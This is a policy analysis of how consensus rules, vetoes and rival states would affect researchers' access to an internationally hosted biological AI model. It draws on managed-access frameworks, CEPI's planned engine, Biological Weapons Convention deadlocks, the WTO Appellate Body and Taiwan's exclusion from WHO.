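# How consensus rules and rival states would affect researchers' access to an internationally hosted biological AI model

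## What an internationally hosted biological model is and who would decide on its users

A biological AI model is an AI system trained on biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules or functions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures, and Evo 2, which was trained on genomes, predicts and generates DNA sequences. Computational design of this general kind has already produced a COVID-19 vaccine, SKYCovione, which was licensed in June 2022. It was the first computationally designed medical product approved anywhere, according to *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research that helped pay for the vaccine.

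The same predictions could help an attacker. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of a tool that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Those estimates could help someone design a vaccine or a more harmful variant. Some researchers therefore want to put a small number of models, or the data behind them, under managed access. Only people whose identity and purpose have been checked could then use them, with stricter checks where the risk is higher.

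An international body could run such a model on its own server. If that body were intergovernmental (created by treaty, with states as members), governments or their appointees would decide who could use the model. Some of those governments are rivals, and one might object to another's scientists. An applicant might also come from a territory that the body does not recognise, and so have no government to represent them there.

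As of October 2026, no intergovernmental body appears to host a biological AI model on these terms. The closest equivalent is a system planned by CEPI, which is not a treaty organisation. States have long decided who may study a dangerous virus, inspect a site or work in a shared laboratory, and that experience is the best available guide to how they would treat an AI model.

### What hosting changes

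A developer who releases a model in full shares its code, training data and weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone with the code, the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it for a new purpose, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Nobody can recall the model after its release, because some copy will probably always be in circulation.

A hosted model stays on the operator's computers. Users send it requests through an application programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. The operator can log each request, notice when one user sends far more than the rest, refuse a request for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, and close an account. Closing an account stops future requests, but the user keeps any designs already received. Some APIs also let users train the model further on their own data without seeing the weights. As Carter and Butchello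 point out, hosting can also widen access, since a small laboratory may lack the computers and expertise to run a downloaded model.

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit security organisation, after six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop. They sort tools into four risk levels and set a looser condition for using a hosted tool than for obtaining a full copy.

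| Risk level | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
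| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automated check of an email address or telephone number and show a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in such tools. Showing a reason to use the tool requires stronger evidence. The user needs a video call or government identity document, plus evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications or conference papers. Showing a specific project requires grant documents, proof of institutional oversight, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans.

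None of these checks involves nationality. They do leave much to judgement, and Carter and Butchello concede that the outcome will depend on the good faith of whoever decides. Several of their interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Interviewees also raised the question of who runs the server, since some foreign researchers might find it hard to take part if a US national laboratory or another arm of the US government ran it. This is probably the best practical argument for an international host, but it holds only if that host's decisions are less partisan.

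*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that the applicant's employer do most of the vetting, in a system modeled on the identity checks banks use against money laundering. Researchers would apply through a university or company, which would vouch for them and their purpose, and the host would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this. A person would have to review the evidence before the host suspended or removed anyone. Hosts would share their exclusion lists so that a researcher removed from one platform could not move to another.

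Their grounds for automatic refusal include being on US government lists, such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List. This is workable for an American company, but it looks close to unworkable for a body with rival states as members, because one member would be writing the blacklist for all the others.

### Controlling the data instead

Access control can also start earlier, with the training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that what a model can do depends heavily on the data used to train it. For example, when the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of the training data, its performance on virus-related tests fell noticeably. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including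 humans), and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, which improved its predictions of viral sequences it had not seen and its ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

On that basis they propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for newly created pathogen data. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, which has no restrictions.

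| Level | What the data could enable a model to predict | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Host range, crossover to humans, environmental stability and evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accreditation of the user's identity |
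| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from likely pandemic families more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their code to a trusted research environment, a locked computing system that only checked and approved outputs may leave. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also stay inside. An international host could run such an environment as easily as it could host a model, and in either case it would have to decide whom to let in.

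Bloomfield and colleagues call the tiers a set of hypotheses. The higher tiers rest on the assumption that training a model on experimental measurements of what a virus does is more dangerous than training it on sequences alone. Yet several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if large models generalise well enough from such data, the tiers would need redrawing. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, raises a more practical doubt about the NTI framework. Its author, who has served on promotion committees, writes that they have only recently learned to reward open-source software and that most would not treat a managed release as a comparable contribution. Academic laboratories, which build many of these models, would then have little reason to release their models this way.

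Bloomfield and colleagues are more specific than most about who should decide. They want an independent US Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. Researchers would get a guaranteed deadline for decisions and could appeal to a neutral body. These protections respond to experience with the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees on access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Those problems arose within one country, with no foreign ministry involved. Bloomfield and colleagues also think their scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Their expectation that countries can agree on basic protocols is the least supported part of the paper.

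### CEPI's planned engine

CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine is the most developed plan for an international system of this kind. *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026) describes a platform that would connect data and AI tools at every stage of a vaccine's life, from tracking an outbreak to preparing documents for regulators, with the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new viral threat. Hatchett runs CEPI, so this description comes from the project's sponsor. The World Economic Forum hosts the project, which formally launched at Davos in January 2026, and CEPI leads its secretariat together with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub. The Technical University of Denmark set up a companion platform for analysing pathogen genomes, which lets users keep ownership and control of their data.

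Access to the engine will be tiered. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, say that users who want riskier capabilities will face stricter verification, and that CEPI means to set clear, objective criteria in advance. (Carter also co-wrote the NTI framework, so the similarity between the two schemes doesn't independently confirm either.) But participants at a workshop that CEPI and the World Health Organization's (WHO) African office held in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted judgements about trusted users and institutions to depend on context. These aims partly conflict, because fixed criteria can exclude a good scientist at an obscure institute, while judging by context gives more discretion to a reviewer, or to a government putting pressure on the reviewer. Carter and Olsen describe the governance as under development and the technical work as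 just beginning.

Governments will not control CEPI's decisions as they do a treaty body's. CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) establish it as a non-profit association under Norwegian law. Its board has twelve voting members. Three represent states or international organisations that invest in CEPI, and one represents non-profit or non-governmental investors. The board itself elects the other eight, who sit in a personal capacity and represent no government. WHO may send a representative, who has no vote and whom the board may exclude from confidential sessions. Most decisions need only a majority of the members attending, and since seven make a quorum, four votes can carry a motion. Removing a board member for serious misconduct takes three-quarters of the whole board. The only decision that must be unanimous is how the members would distribute CEPI's assets if they dissolved it.

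Apart from that one question, no single state can block a decision under these rules. States could still gain influence by hosting computing hubs. According to CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, the organisation is working with governments and institutions on a worldwide network of these hubs, through which researchers in different regions would reach the engine. Each hub will be subject to its host state's law unless an agreement grants immunity. A host state might therefore be able to keep certain foreigners off its hub without a seat on CEPI's board.

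### Three decisions, and where politics can enter

Whoever runs a hosted model has to decide whether to admit researchers, refuse them or revoke their access. A refusal has a date and can come with reasons, and the applicant can appeal against it if there is somewhere to appeal to. If a committee never decides on an application, the researcher is also left without access but has no decision to challenge. The default, meaning what happens when the body reaches no decision, can therefore matter as much as the voting rule. Usually, new applicants stay out by default and existing users keep their access.

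A government that opposes an applicant can intervene at several points, and objecting to the person by name is only the most visible way to do so.

Membership is decided first. If only institutions in member states may apply, or only those that a member government endorses, then deciding which governments belong also decides many applications before anyone files them. The general criteria come next. A rule against anyone on a particular sanctions list is neutral in form, but its effect depends entirely on who compiles the list. A rule that an applicant's institution must have a biosafety committee is less obviously political, though it will also favour some countries.

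States can also influence access through the appointment of reviewers. Even a committee of scientists serving in a personal capacity is open to this, because a government that cannot vote on an applicant may be able to vote on the reviewers or hold up their appointment. Finally, a member can object to a particular researcher or laboratory. Such objections are easier for outsiders to see and more embarrassing for the government concerned, which may be a reason to prefer the other three routes.

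### The decision rules

Several of the terms for how a body decides sound alike and have different effects:

- Majority vote: a proposal passes if more than half of the votes cast are in favour. Many bodies ask for a larger share, often two-thirds, on weightier matters.
- Unanimity: every member has to vote in favour, so on a strict reading even an abstention defeats the proposal.
- Consensus: the body adopts a proposal without a vote because no member formally objects. Abstaining or staying silent does not block it.
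- Veto: the power of one member to stop a decision. A treaty may grant it expressly, or it may simply arise because the members always decide by consensus.
- Reverse consensus: a proposal takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so that one supporter is enough to carry it. The World Trade Organization has used this rule for rulings in trade disputes.

WHO is an example of how far practice can differ from written voting rules. It is an obvious candidate to host a model, partly because one of its committees already reviews research on live smallpox virus. Its highest body is the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting in which each member state has one vote. Article 60 of the WHO Constitution requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting on important questions, which include adopting treaties, amending the Constitution and approving agreements with the United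 Nations and other intergovernmental organisations. A simple majority decides other questions, and can also add new categories to those that need two-thirds. The same rules apply to similar matters in WHO's Executive Board and committees. Article 60 does not name criteria for access to an AI model, so a simple majority could presumably adopt them unless the Assembly chose to require two-thirds.

WHO's rules therefore give no member a veto over such criteria, but the Assembly takes most decisions by consensus. Delegations negotiate a text until nobody objects, and they vote if that fails or a member insists. The possibility of a vote limits what an objector can demand. It is less clear how much it limits a state that objects to a single researcher, since other governments may not think one scientist's access is worth an open dispute.

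### One objection among 190

A little arithmetic shows how demanding consensus is in a large body. Suppose that 190 members, roughly the size of WHO, admit researchers by consensus, and that each member independently has a 1% chance of objecting to any given applicant. The application succeeds only if all 190 stay silent:

0.99^190 ≈ 0.15

So about 15% of applicants get in, although each government is 99% likely to approve any one of them. If the chance of an objection falls to 0.1% per member, the figure rises to 0.999^190, or about 83%, which still excludes about one applicant in six. Under a majority vote with the original 1%, an applicant would face about two objectors on average and would practically always get in. A committee of twelve that also required consensus, with the same 1% chance of an objection per member, would admit about 89%.

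If both granting and ending access require consensus, any member state can block a new researcher, and a user's own government can stop the body from closing a dangerous user's account, even when the other 189 members have read the logs and want it closed. The body would therefore be stricter with newcomers, whom it knows least about, than with users whose conduct it has observed. Making every account expire after a year would remove this leniency, but any rival state could then block a researcher's renewal.

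The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and it can make the formula overstate or understate refusals. Allied governments tend to object to the same people. If ten allies always object together, they keep out no more applicants than one of them would alone, so the formula overstates refusals. It understates them for researchers whose country has a rival in the body. If one member always objects to applicants from a particular country and the other 189 never do, the average chance of an objection is 1 in 190, or about 0.5%. With that average, the formula gives these applicants a 37% chance of admission, but their real chance is zero. An applicant from a country with no rivals in the body may be certain to get in.

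Objections can also lead to retaliation. When a state blocks a named scientist, that scientist's government sees who objected and can block the next applicant from that state in return. Fear of this may keep most governments from objecting for years, making a consensus rule look harmless. Once one state does object, researchers from both countries may be denied access.

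## One state's objection: the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Trade Organization

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its members, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran, decide by consensus, so its meetings show what rival states do when any of them can block the rest. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also works by consensus, but in 1995 it adopted an exception that prevents a government from blocking a ruling against itself. The exception worked for almost 25 years, until the United States disabled the dispute system by blocking the appointment of appeal judges.

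### The deadlock of 2001 and the working group of 2022

The Convention has no inspectors and hardly any permanent staff. Its members' rules of procedure allow them to vote, but according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) a vote would be unprecedented, because most governments fear being in the minority on some later question. The veto therefore rests on habit. (CBW Events publishes daily reports on the meetings by the analyst Richard Guthrie. Much of the public record of who objected to what comes from him, and he marks off his opinions from his reporting.)

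Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendment could fix it. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of American biodefence programmes and companies at risk. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States but, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the need for consensus prevented them.

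Nothing replaced the protocol for 21 years. In December 2022 the members, by then 184 states, agreed to create a working group on strengthening the Convention. They gave it seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and international cooperation, and 60 days of meetings spread over four years. They asked the group, which also decides by consensus, to recommend how to set up two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation and assistance.

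### What the working group has failed to agree

The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, wanted both bodies to be running in 2025. He proposed a special conference to establish them while work on the other topics continued. On the evening of 12 December 2024, a day before the session was due to end, Russia halted the talks. Its objection, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), concerned whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 mandate, which deals with the group's final report, also applied to the two new bodies. Meyer told the members the next morning that, under this reading, the group would have to finish every item on its agenda before either body could start. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's interpretation.

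Russia did not oppose a scientific body in principle, since in the same month the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) listed a scientific advisory committee among Russia's own initiatives for the Convention. A state can favour a proposal and still veto it because it objects to the timing or the terms.

The other members could have tried to get around the objection by calling a special conference. Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that one would meet if a majority of members asked for it, and France prepared a declaration for them to sign. No special conference followed. Even if one had, Russia could have blocked its decisions too, unless the members were willing to vote.

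The public session on 13 December also showed how a consensus system can hide an objector's identity. By tradition, nobody names a state in public for an objection it made in private consultations. Nearly 40 speakers addressed the session, many to express regret, and Belgium asked which state had objected. The chair closed the meeting without an answer, although Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate to speak. The yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, identifies the objector only as "one State party". If an access committee adopted the same custom, a refused researcher might never learn which government had blocked the application, and fear of retaliation would do little to discourage objections.

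CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes Iran's objections as substantive, and Russia's as the use of procedure to prevent a discussion of substance. Iran wanted all parts of the mandate treated equally, while most delegations were ready to give the two new bodies more attention. In December 2025 Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier debates. The session ended with about half the draft report agreed and no final report.

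The annual meeting of all the members, which followed a few days later, was scheduled for three days but lasted one. Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part, as it had in the two previous years, and without agreed rules of procedure the members could not discuss anything of substance. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly backed Russia. If a body approved researchers' access to the model at meetings like these, a dispute about observers could prevent it from approving anyone for three years.

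The most recent session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, again adopted only a procedural report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations had accepted 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally. That figure may overstate how close the group is to success, because delegations accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole, and if the whole fails, nobody has to honour the parts. The chair had also set aside the most divisive matters at the start of the week, including whether the new bodies should work by consensus.

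The United States, like Russia and Iran, was an obstacle in August. It alone refused to join a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. It also resisted letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund, and didn't make its reasons clear. It wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China has promoted, while China said it had already accepted weaker wording than it wanted. At one point the United States and Iran both asked for more time to study a text.

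The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate runs out. Bencini warned in August that the whole process could collapse without agreement. Guthrie is not pessimistic about the outcome and points out that negotiators often settle the hardest points only when a deadline is close.

For a hosted AI model, this history matters most for how the access criteria are written. If member states had to agree on every line of the access rules before the server could open, one government could keep the model closed to everyone by contesting a phrase. That government's scientists would lose access too, but it might not mind if it had a good model of its own.

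### A committee that must heed one dissenter

In September 2022 Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee for the Convention. According to a Russian defence ministry statement reported by News.ru, states would have equal rights and equal geographical representation on the committee, and its final decision would have to take account of an alternative view even if only one state held it.

The effect depends on what "take account of" means. It could require the committee only to record the dissent before deciding as it likes, or to change its decision until the dissenter can accept it, which amounts to a veto.

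The weak reading does little harm in a committee that only gives advice. A report can say that most experts think a technique is dangerous and one disagrees, and readers can judge for themselves. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that, at the February 2026 session, many of the delegations that asked for consensus reports from the new scientific body accepted that it could set out differing opinions.

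A panel that reviews users cannot split its conclusion like this, since the applicant either gets an account or does not. Suppose 24 of the panel's 25 members want to admit a virologist and one does not. The panel could admit her and publish the dissent, or admit her under conditions such as closer logging or a block on certain queries. It could also ask for more evidence, which would delay her access. Russia's wording would permit any of these, but it would also let the dissenter claim that the panel had broken the rule if it admitted her, with or without conditions.

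The wording is also a problem because it refers to a state's view, whereas experts serving in a personal capacity are supposed to speak for themselves. If a reviewer's dissent carries special weight because it is treated as a government's view, that government will probably contact the reviewer before the meeting.

Still, a lone dissenter is sometimes right, because one government may know that an applicant's institute works for a weapons programme when the others do not. A panel could take such objections seriously without giving any state a veto. It could require the dissenter to give evidence about the applicant or the project, and the majority to answer in writing before it decides. Some governments would refuse to disclose intelligence on these terms. Whatever its voting rule, the panel would then face a hard choice between trusting an unexplained warning and ignoring it.

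### Article X and the right to share in biology

Under Article X of the Convention, members agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in it. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. Iran has long argued that sanctions and refused export licences breach these duties because they keep laboratory equipment, medicines and knowledge from countries that want them for peaceful ends. The working group's drafts refer to such sanctions as "unilateral coercive measures".

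States that restrict exports reply by citing Article III, which forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them. A fermenter or a virus sample can be used in a vaccine plant or a weapons programme, so these states argue that they have to judge the buyer before anything is shipped, and that licensing is how they meet their duty under Article III. They insist that each government alone has the right to decide, and they deny that their controls do much harm to legitimate trade.

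Both sides can appeal to the text, and no one has the authority to decide which is right. As Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University note, each member interprets for itself what Article X covers and what would count as compliance. Importing countries want a way to challenge export refusals, but exporting countries oppose creating one. In August 2026, delegations agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions, but only after rewording it to recall what earlier conferences had said, and they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open.

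If an international host refused a researcher access to a biological AI model, her government could fairly easily adapt Iran's argument. It would say that the model embodies scientific information and that she wants to use it for a vaccine. It would then argue that the states running the host had promised the fullest possible exchange for such purposes and broke that promise by refusing her.

The host's members could answer that Article X doesn't entitle any particular person to any particular tool, and that Article III requires caution. This would be a good answer if the panel had found that the applicant could not describe a project, or that her institution had no biosafety oversight. If the panel had refused her because of her nationality, or because she was on another member's sanctions list, the refusal would support Iran's case. Hosting also weakens the usual defence of export controls,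 which is that an exporter can't see how a fermenter is used after shipping it. A host can watch how a researcher uses the model and close her account, so it has less reason to refuse her in advance.

The Convention has no court to decide such a complaint. A member can take an alleged breach to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto. The complaint would therefore be more useful as leverage. An aggrieved government could hold up the host's budget, criteria or next panel of reviewers until its scientist was given access. If those decisions needed consensus, it could do so alone.

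### How reverse consensus works at the WTO

Before 1995, adopting a ruling in a trade dispute required a consensus that included the losing country, so that country could block the ruling, and sometimes did. When governments created the WTO, they switched to reverse consensus for the main steps of a dispute, so that only a unanimous rejection can stop a ruling. Every member still sits on the Dispute Settlement Body, which adopts the rulings, but the winner has no reason to reject a ruling in its favor, so adoption is automatic in practice.

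The rules run as follows from the complaint to the penalty. The last row, on appointments, keeps the ordinary form of consensus.

| Step | What happens if members disagree |
|---|---|
| A country asks for a panel to hear its complaint | The panel goes ahead, at the latest at the second meeting, unless every member opposes it |
| The two sides choose the panellists | If they cannot agree within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them |
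| The panel reports | The report takes effect unless every member rejects it or one side appeals |
| The Appellate Body rules on an appeal | The ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it |
| The loser does not comply | The winner may retaliate, for example with tariffs, within set limits, unless every member opposes this |
| A seat on the Appellate Body falls vacant | The seat stays empty until every member accepts a candidate |

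Under reverse consensus, a review panel's recommendations on access to a hosted model would stand unless every state agreed to reject them. Suppose that a panel recommends admitting an Iranian virologist and the United States objects. The objection would keep her out under ordinary consensus, but not under reverse consensus, because Iran will not join a vote to reject her. If the panel later finds that she has misused the model and recommends closing her account, Iran cannot prevent the closure, because the United States will not join a vote to keep the account open. Reverse consensus therefore removes the bias towards existing users that arises when both admission and removal need consensus.

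It also leaves almost no political check on a bad recommendation. Iran's support alone would give the virologist access, even if every other member thought the reviewers had made a dangerous mistake. Governments accepted this at the WTO partly because they could appeal, and they had a strong reason to care about who heard the appeals.

### How the United States emptied the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. Members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. In 2016, under President Obama, the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, openly saying that it disagreed with rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every attempt to fill vacancies. It complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had expired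 and treated its own past rulings as binding. Above all, it charged that the judges had invented obligations that no government had accepted, especially limits on duties against underpriced imports.

Other members shared some of these complaints, and in 2019 they discussed a text that restated the limits on the judges' powers. The United States rejected it. The terms of two of the three remaining judges ended on 10 December 2019, and the third could not hear an appeal alone. Her term ended in November 2020, and the seats have been empty since.

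Reverse consensus still applies to panel reports, but a losing country can now block a report by appealing, which in effect restores the veto that governments removed in 1995. The report cannot take effect until the appeal is over, and the appeal cannot be completed while the appeals body has no judges. The United States itself did this within days, in a steel dispute with India, and Indonesia did the same in 2022 after losing a case over its ban on nickel ore exports.

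By 2025, a group of 130 members had proposed more than 80 times to fill the vacant seats on the WTO's appeals body, and the United States had blocked the proposal each time. WTO members had also promised to restore a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024, but missed the deadline. Some trade lawyers have argued that members could appoint judges by majority vote, which the WTO's general rules allow in some circumstances, but governments have not been willing to try. Several dozen members, including the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, have instead agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. This arrangement works for the members that joined, but the United States is not one of them.

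The WTO's first-level panels have kept hearing cases. The same government could have obstructed them if the Director-General had no power to appoint panellists when the two sides disagree. Appointments to the Appellate Body had no such fallback. An AI host would therefore need to protect both individual access decisions and the appointment of the people who make them from a single state's veto. If those people serve four-year terms, a government that blocks every appointment and reappointment will empty the access panel within four years, without having to object to any researcher. New applicants would then be excluded by default.

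The danger would be smaller if reviewers stayed in office until replaced, or if a named official could fill any seat that members had left vacant for, say, three months. A single long term would also help. Chang's successors might have worried about which governments their decisions would annoy, but a reviewer who cannot serve again has less reason to.

One state could block appointments to the Biological Weapons Convention's proposed scientific body, as one could at the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. Under the plan that gained support in February 2026, governments would nominate experts, the body's chair would compile a list of up to 25, and a review conference would adopt the list as a package. Adopting it as a package makes it awkward to strike out one person, but also lets one state hold up the whole list. Review conferences meet about every five years. Delegates asked in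 February what would happen if the conference failed to agree, but had no settled answer.

### The case for consensus

Despite many examples of obstruction, governments keep choosing consensus because an international body has few means of forcing a state to do anything. An AI host would need its members to pay for the computers, vouch for their institutions, report misuse and punish their own citizens for it. A government that had lost a vote on the access rules could neglect all of this, or leave and build a model with looser rules. It would have less excuse if it could have blocked the rules and chose not to.

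The December 2022 agreement is good evidence that consensus can produce results among rivals. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and was accusing the United States, without producing proof, of running secret weapons laboratories there. The Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, in *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*, reported that Russian resistance was the main reason all other disarmament efforts had failed that year. Yet both governments accepted the working group. In a statement carried in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the United States called the text a step forward while admitting that it lacked some improvements Washington had wanted.

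Consensus also protects unpopular countries, because a state can veto criteria that would shut out all of its scientists. Under majority voting, a large alliance could adopt such criteria over that state's objection. But if individual applicants also needed consensus approval, the state's rivals could veto its scientists one at a time. A researcher from an isolated country therefore has reason to want consensus for setting the criteria but not for deciding individual applications.

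The claim that states carry out what they have agreed to is harder to support. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it freely, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States accepted the WTO's appeal system in 1994 and later made it unworkable. But governments have usually complied in the end with WTO rulings they had no power to block. After the Appellate Body found that a large American tax break for exporters was an illegal subsidy, the European Union imposed retaliatory tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. The United States had accepted the system that produced the ruling, though not the ruling itself, and it stood to lose money by holding out. An AI host could apply pressure by withdrawing access, but this would matter only to governments whose scientists had no comparable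 model at home.

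## Taiwan's exclusion from the World Health Organization

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people whose government calls itself the Republic of China. The People's Republic of China, which governs the mainland, claims the island as its territory. Only about a dozen of WHO's members have diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and WHO does not treat it as a state. China has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly for ten years without using a formal veto. China has also had a say in which Taiwanese experts may attend WHO's technical meetings, which are closer to the work of a hosted AI model.

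### How the Assembly leaves Taiwan off its agenda

Each spring, several of Taiwan's allies ask the World Health Assembly to add an item to its agenda on inviting Taiwan as an observer, which could speak but not vote. Eleven countries did so in 2024, including Paraguay, Guatemala and Tuvalu, according to WHO's *Proposal for supplementary agenda item* (2024). The request goes to the General Committee, a group of 25 delegates that settles the agenda, and the committee advises against the item. Two speakers then argue for including it and two against. The Assembly follows the committee's advice and leaves the item off the agenda, so its members never decide whether to invite Taiwan.

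On 18 May 2026, members of the World Health Organization rejected a proposal to invite Taiwan to their annual assembly, keeping it out for the tenth year in a row. Raynold Oilouch, the vice president of Palau, and José Ortellado, Paraguay's deputy health minister, spoke in favour (Focus Taiwan, *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*). Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, and a Pakistani diplomat spoke against. Oilouch argued that excluding Taiwan weakens disease surveillance and delays information sharing. The Chinese delegation did not accept Taiwan's participation "in any form" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly*). The People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists that follows the Assembly, recorded that the members accepted the committee's recommendation.

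Majority voting can protect a researcher from one hostile government, but it would not have helped Taiwan. China has only one vote in this procedure, but most members side with it. The Assembly rejected the proposal by 128 votes to 19 in 1997 and by 133 to 25 in 2004. The United States accepted China's argument in 1997, according to the international lawyer Talmon (2020) in *Germany supports Taiwan’s participation in the WHA as an observer*, but had changed sides by 2004. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Healthy Choice For China* reports that the other votes in favour came from Japan and the 23 countries that then recognised Taiwan. In 2007 Taiwan applied for full membership instead, and members voted 148 to 17 to cut off the debate, according to Ching (2007) in *Taiwan’s Seat at WHO*.

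Taiwan's supporters have reason to avoid another vote. In May 2005 Taiwan's vice foreign minister, Michael Kau, was threatening to seek one to get a letter from WHO about Taiwan's part in the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on reporting outbreaks. He would accept a debate with two speakers on each side if he got a draft of the letter. *Taiwan Does Not Plan to Release WHO-PRC MOU* (2005), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, in effect the US embassy, records that American diplomats warned him against a vote unless Taiwan could show a significant gain in support, and that Kau agreed it probably couldn't.

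### Invitations from the Director-General

WHO's Director-General, who heads its staff, can also invite observers directly, and Taiwan attended on this basis from 2009 to 2016. In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States, Germany and six other countries asked the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to invite Taiwan again. WHO's principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, replied that Tedros had no mandate to do so because the members held divergent views.

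Fletcher (2020), in *Swelling Bloc Of WHO Member States Proposes Invitation To Taiwan*, quotes Solomon as saying that Directors-General issue invitations only when "all" member states clearly support them, but the word "all" does not appear in Talmon's quotation of the same answer. If all members must agree, China has a veto over invitations that it does not have over the Assembly's agenda; otherwise, broad support might be enough. The legal scholar Chen (2020), in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, disputes that invitations depend on member states' support and argues that the rules and past practice leave the choice to the Director-General.

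Staff who run a hosted model could be in the same position. Even if the rules let them admit a Taiwanese scientist, they might decide they should not do so while member states disagree.

WHO's invitations to Taiwan in 2009–2016 depended on Taiwanese politics. Ma Ying-jeou became president in 2008 and improved relations with Beijing. His party, the Kuomintang, accepted that there was one China but disagreed with Beijing about which government was legitimate. In April 2009 WHO faxed an invitation to the health department of "Chinese Taipei". For *The limits of global health diplomacy*, Herington and Lee (2014) interviewed nine people who knew about the campaign for observer status. They conclude that years of lobbying by doctors and health officials had kept attention on the question, but that China gave way only after the change of government. Earlier bids under cautious names such as "Taiwan,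 health entity" had failed. Nobody from the Chinese government agreed to an interview, so the account of Beijing's motives is partly inferred.

Tsai Ing-wen, whose Democratic Progressive Party rejects the one-China formula, succeeded Ma in 2016. Taiwan's last invitation to the Assembly arrived days before she took office that May and was the first to mention the one-China principle (Taipei Times, 2019). Taiwan received no invitation in 2017. China told the Assembly that the "political foundation" for Taiwan's participation was gone, Hong Kong Free Press reported.

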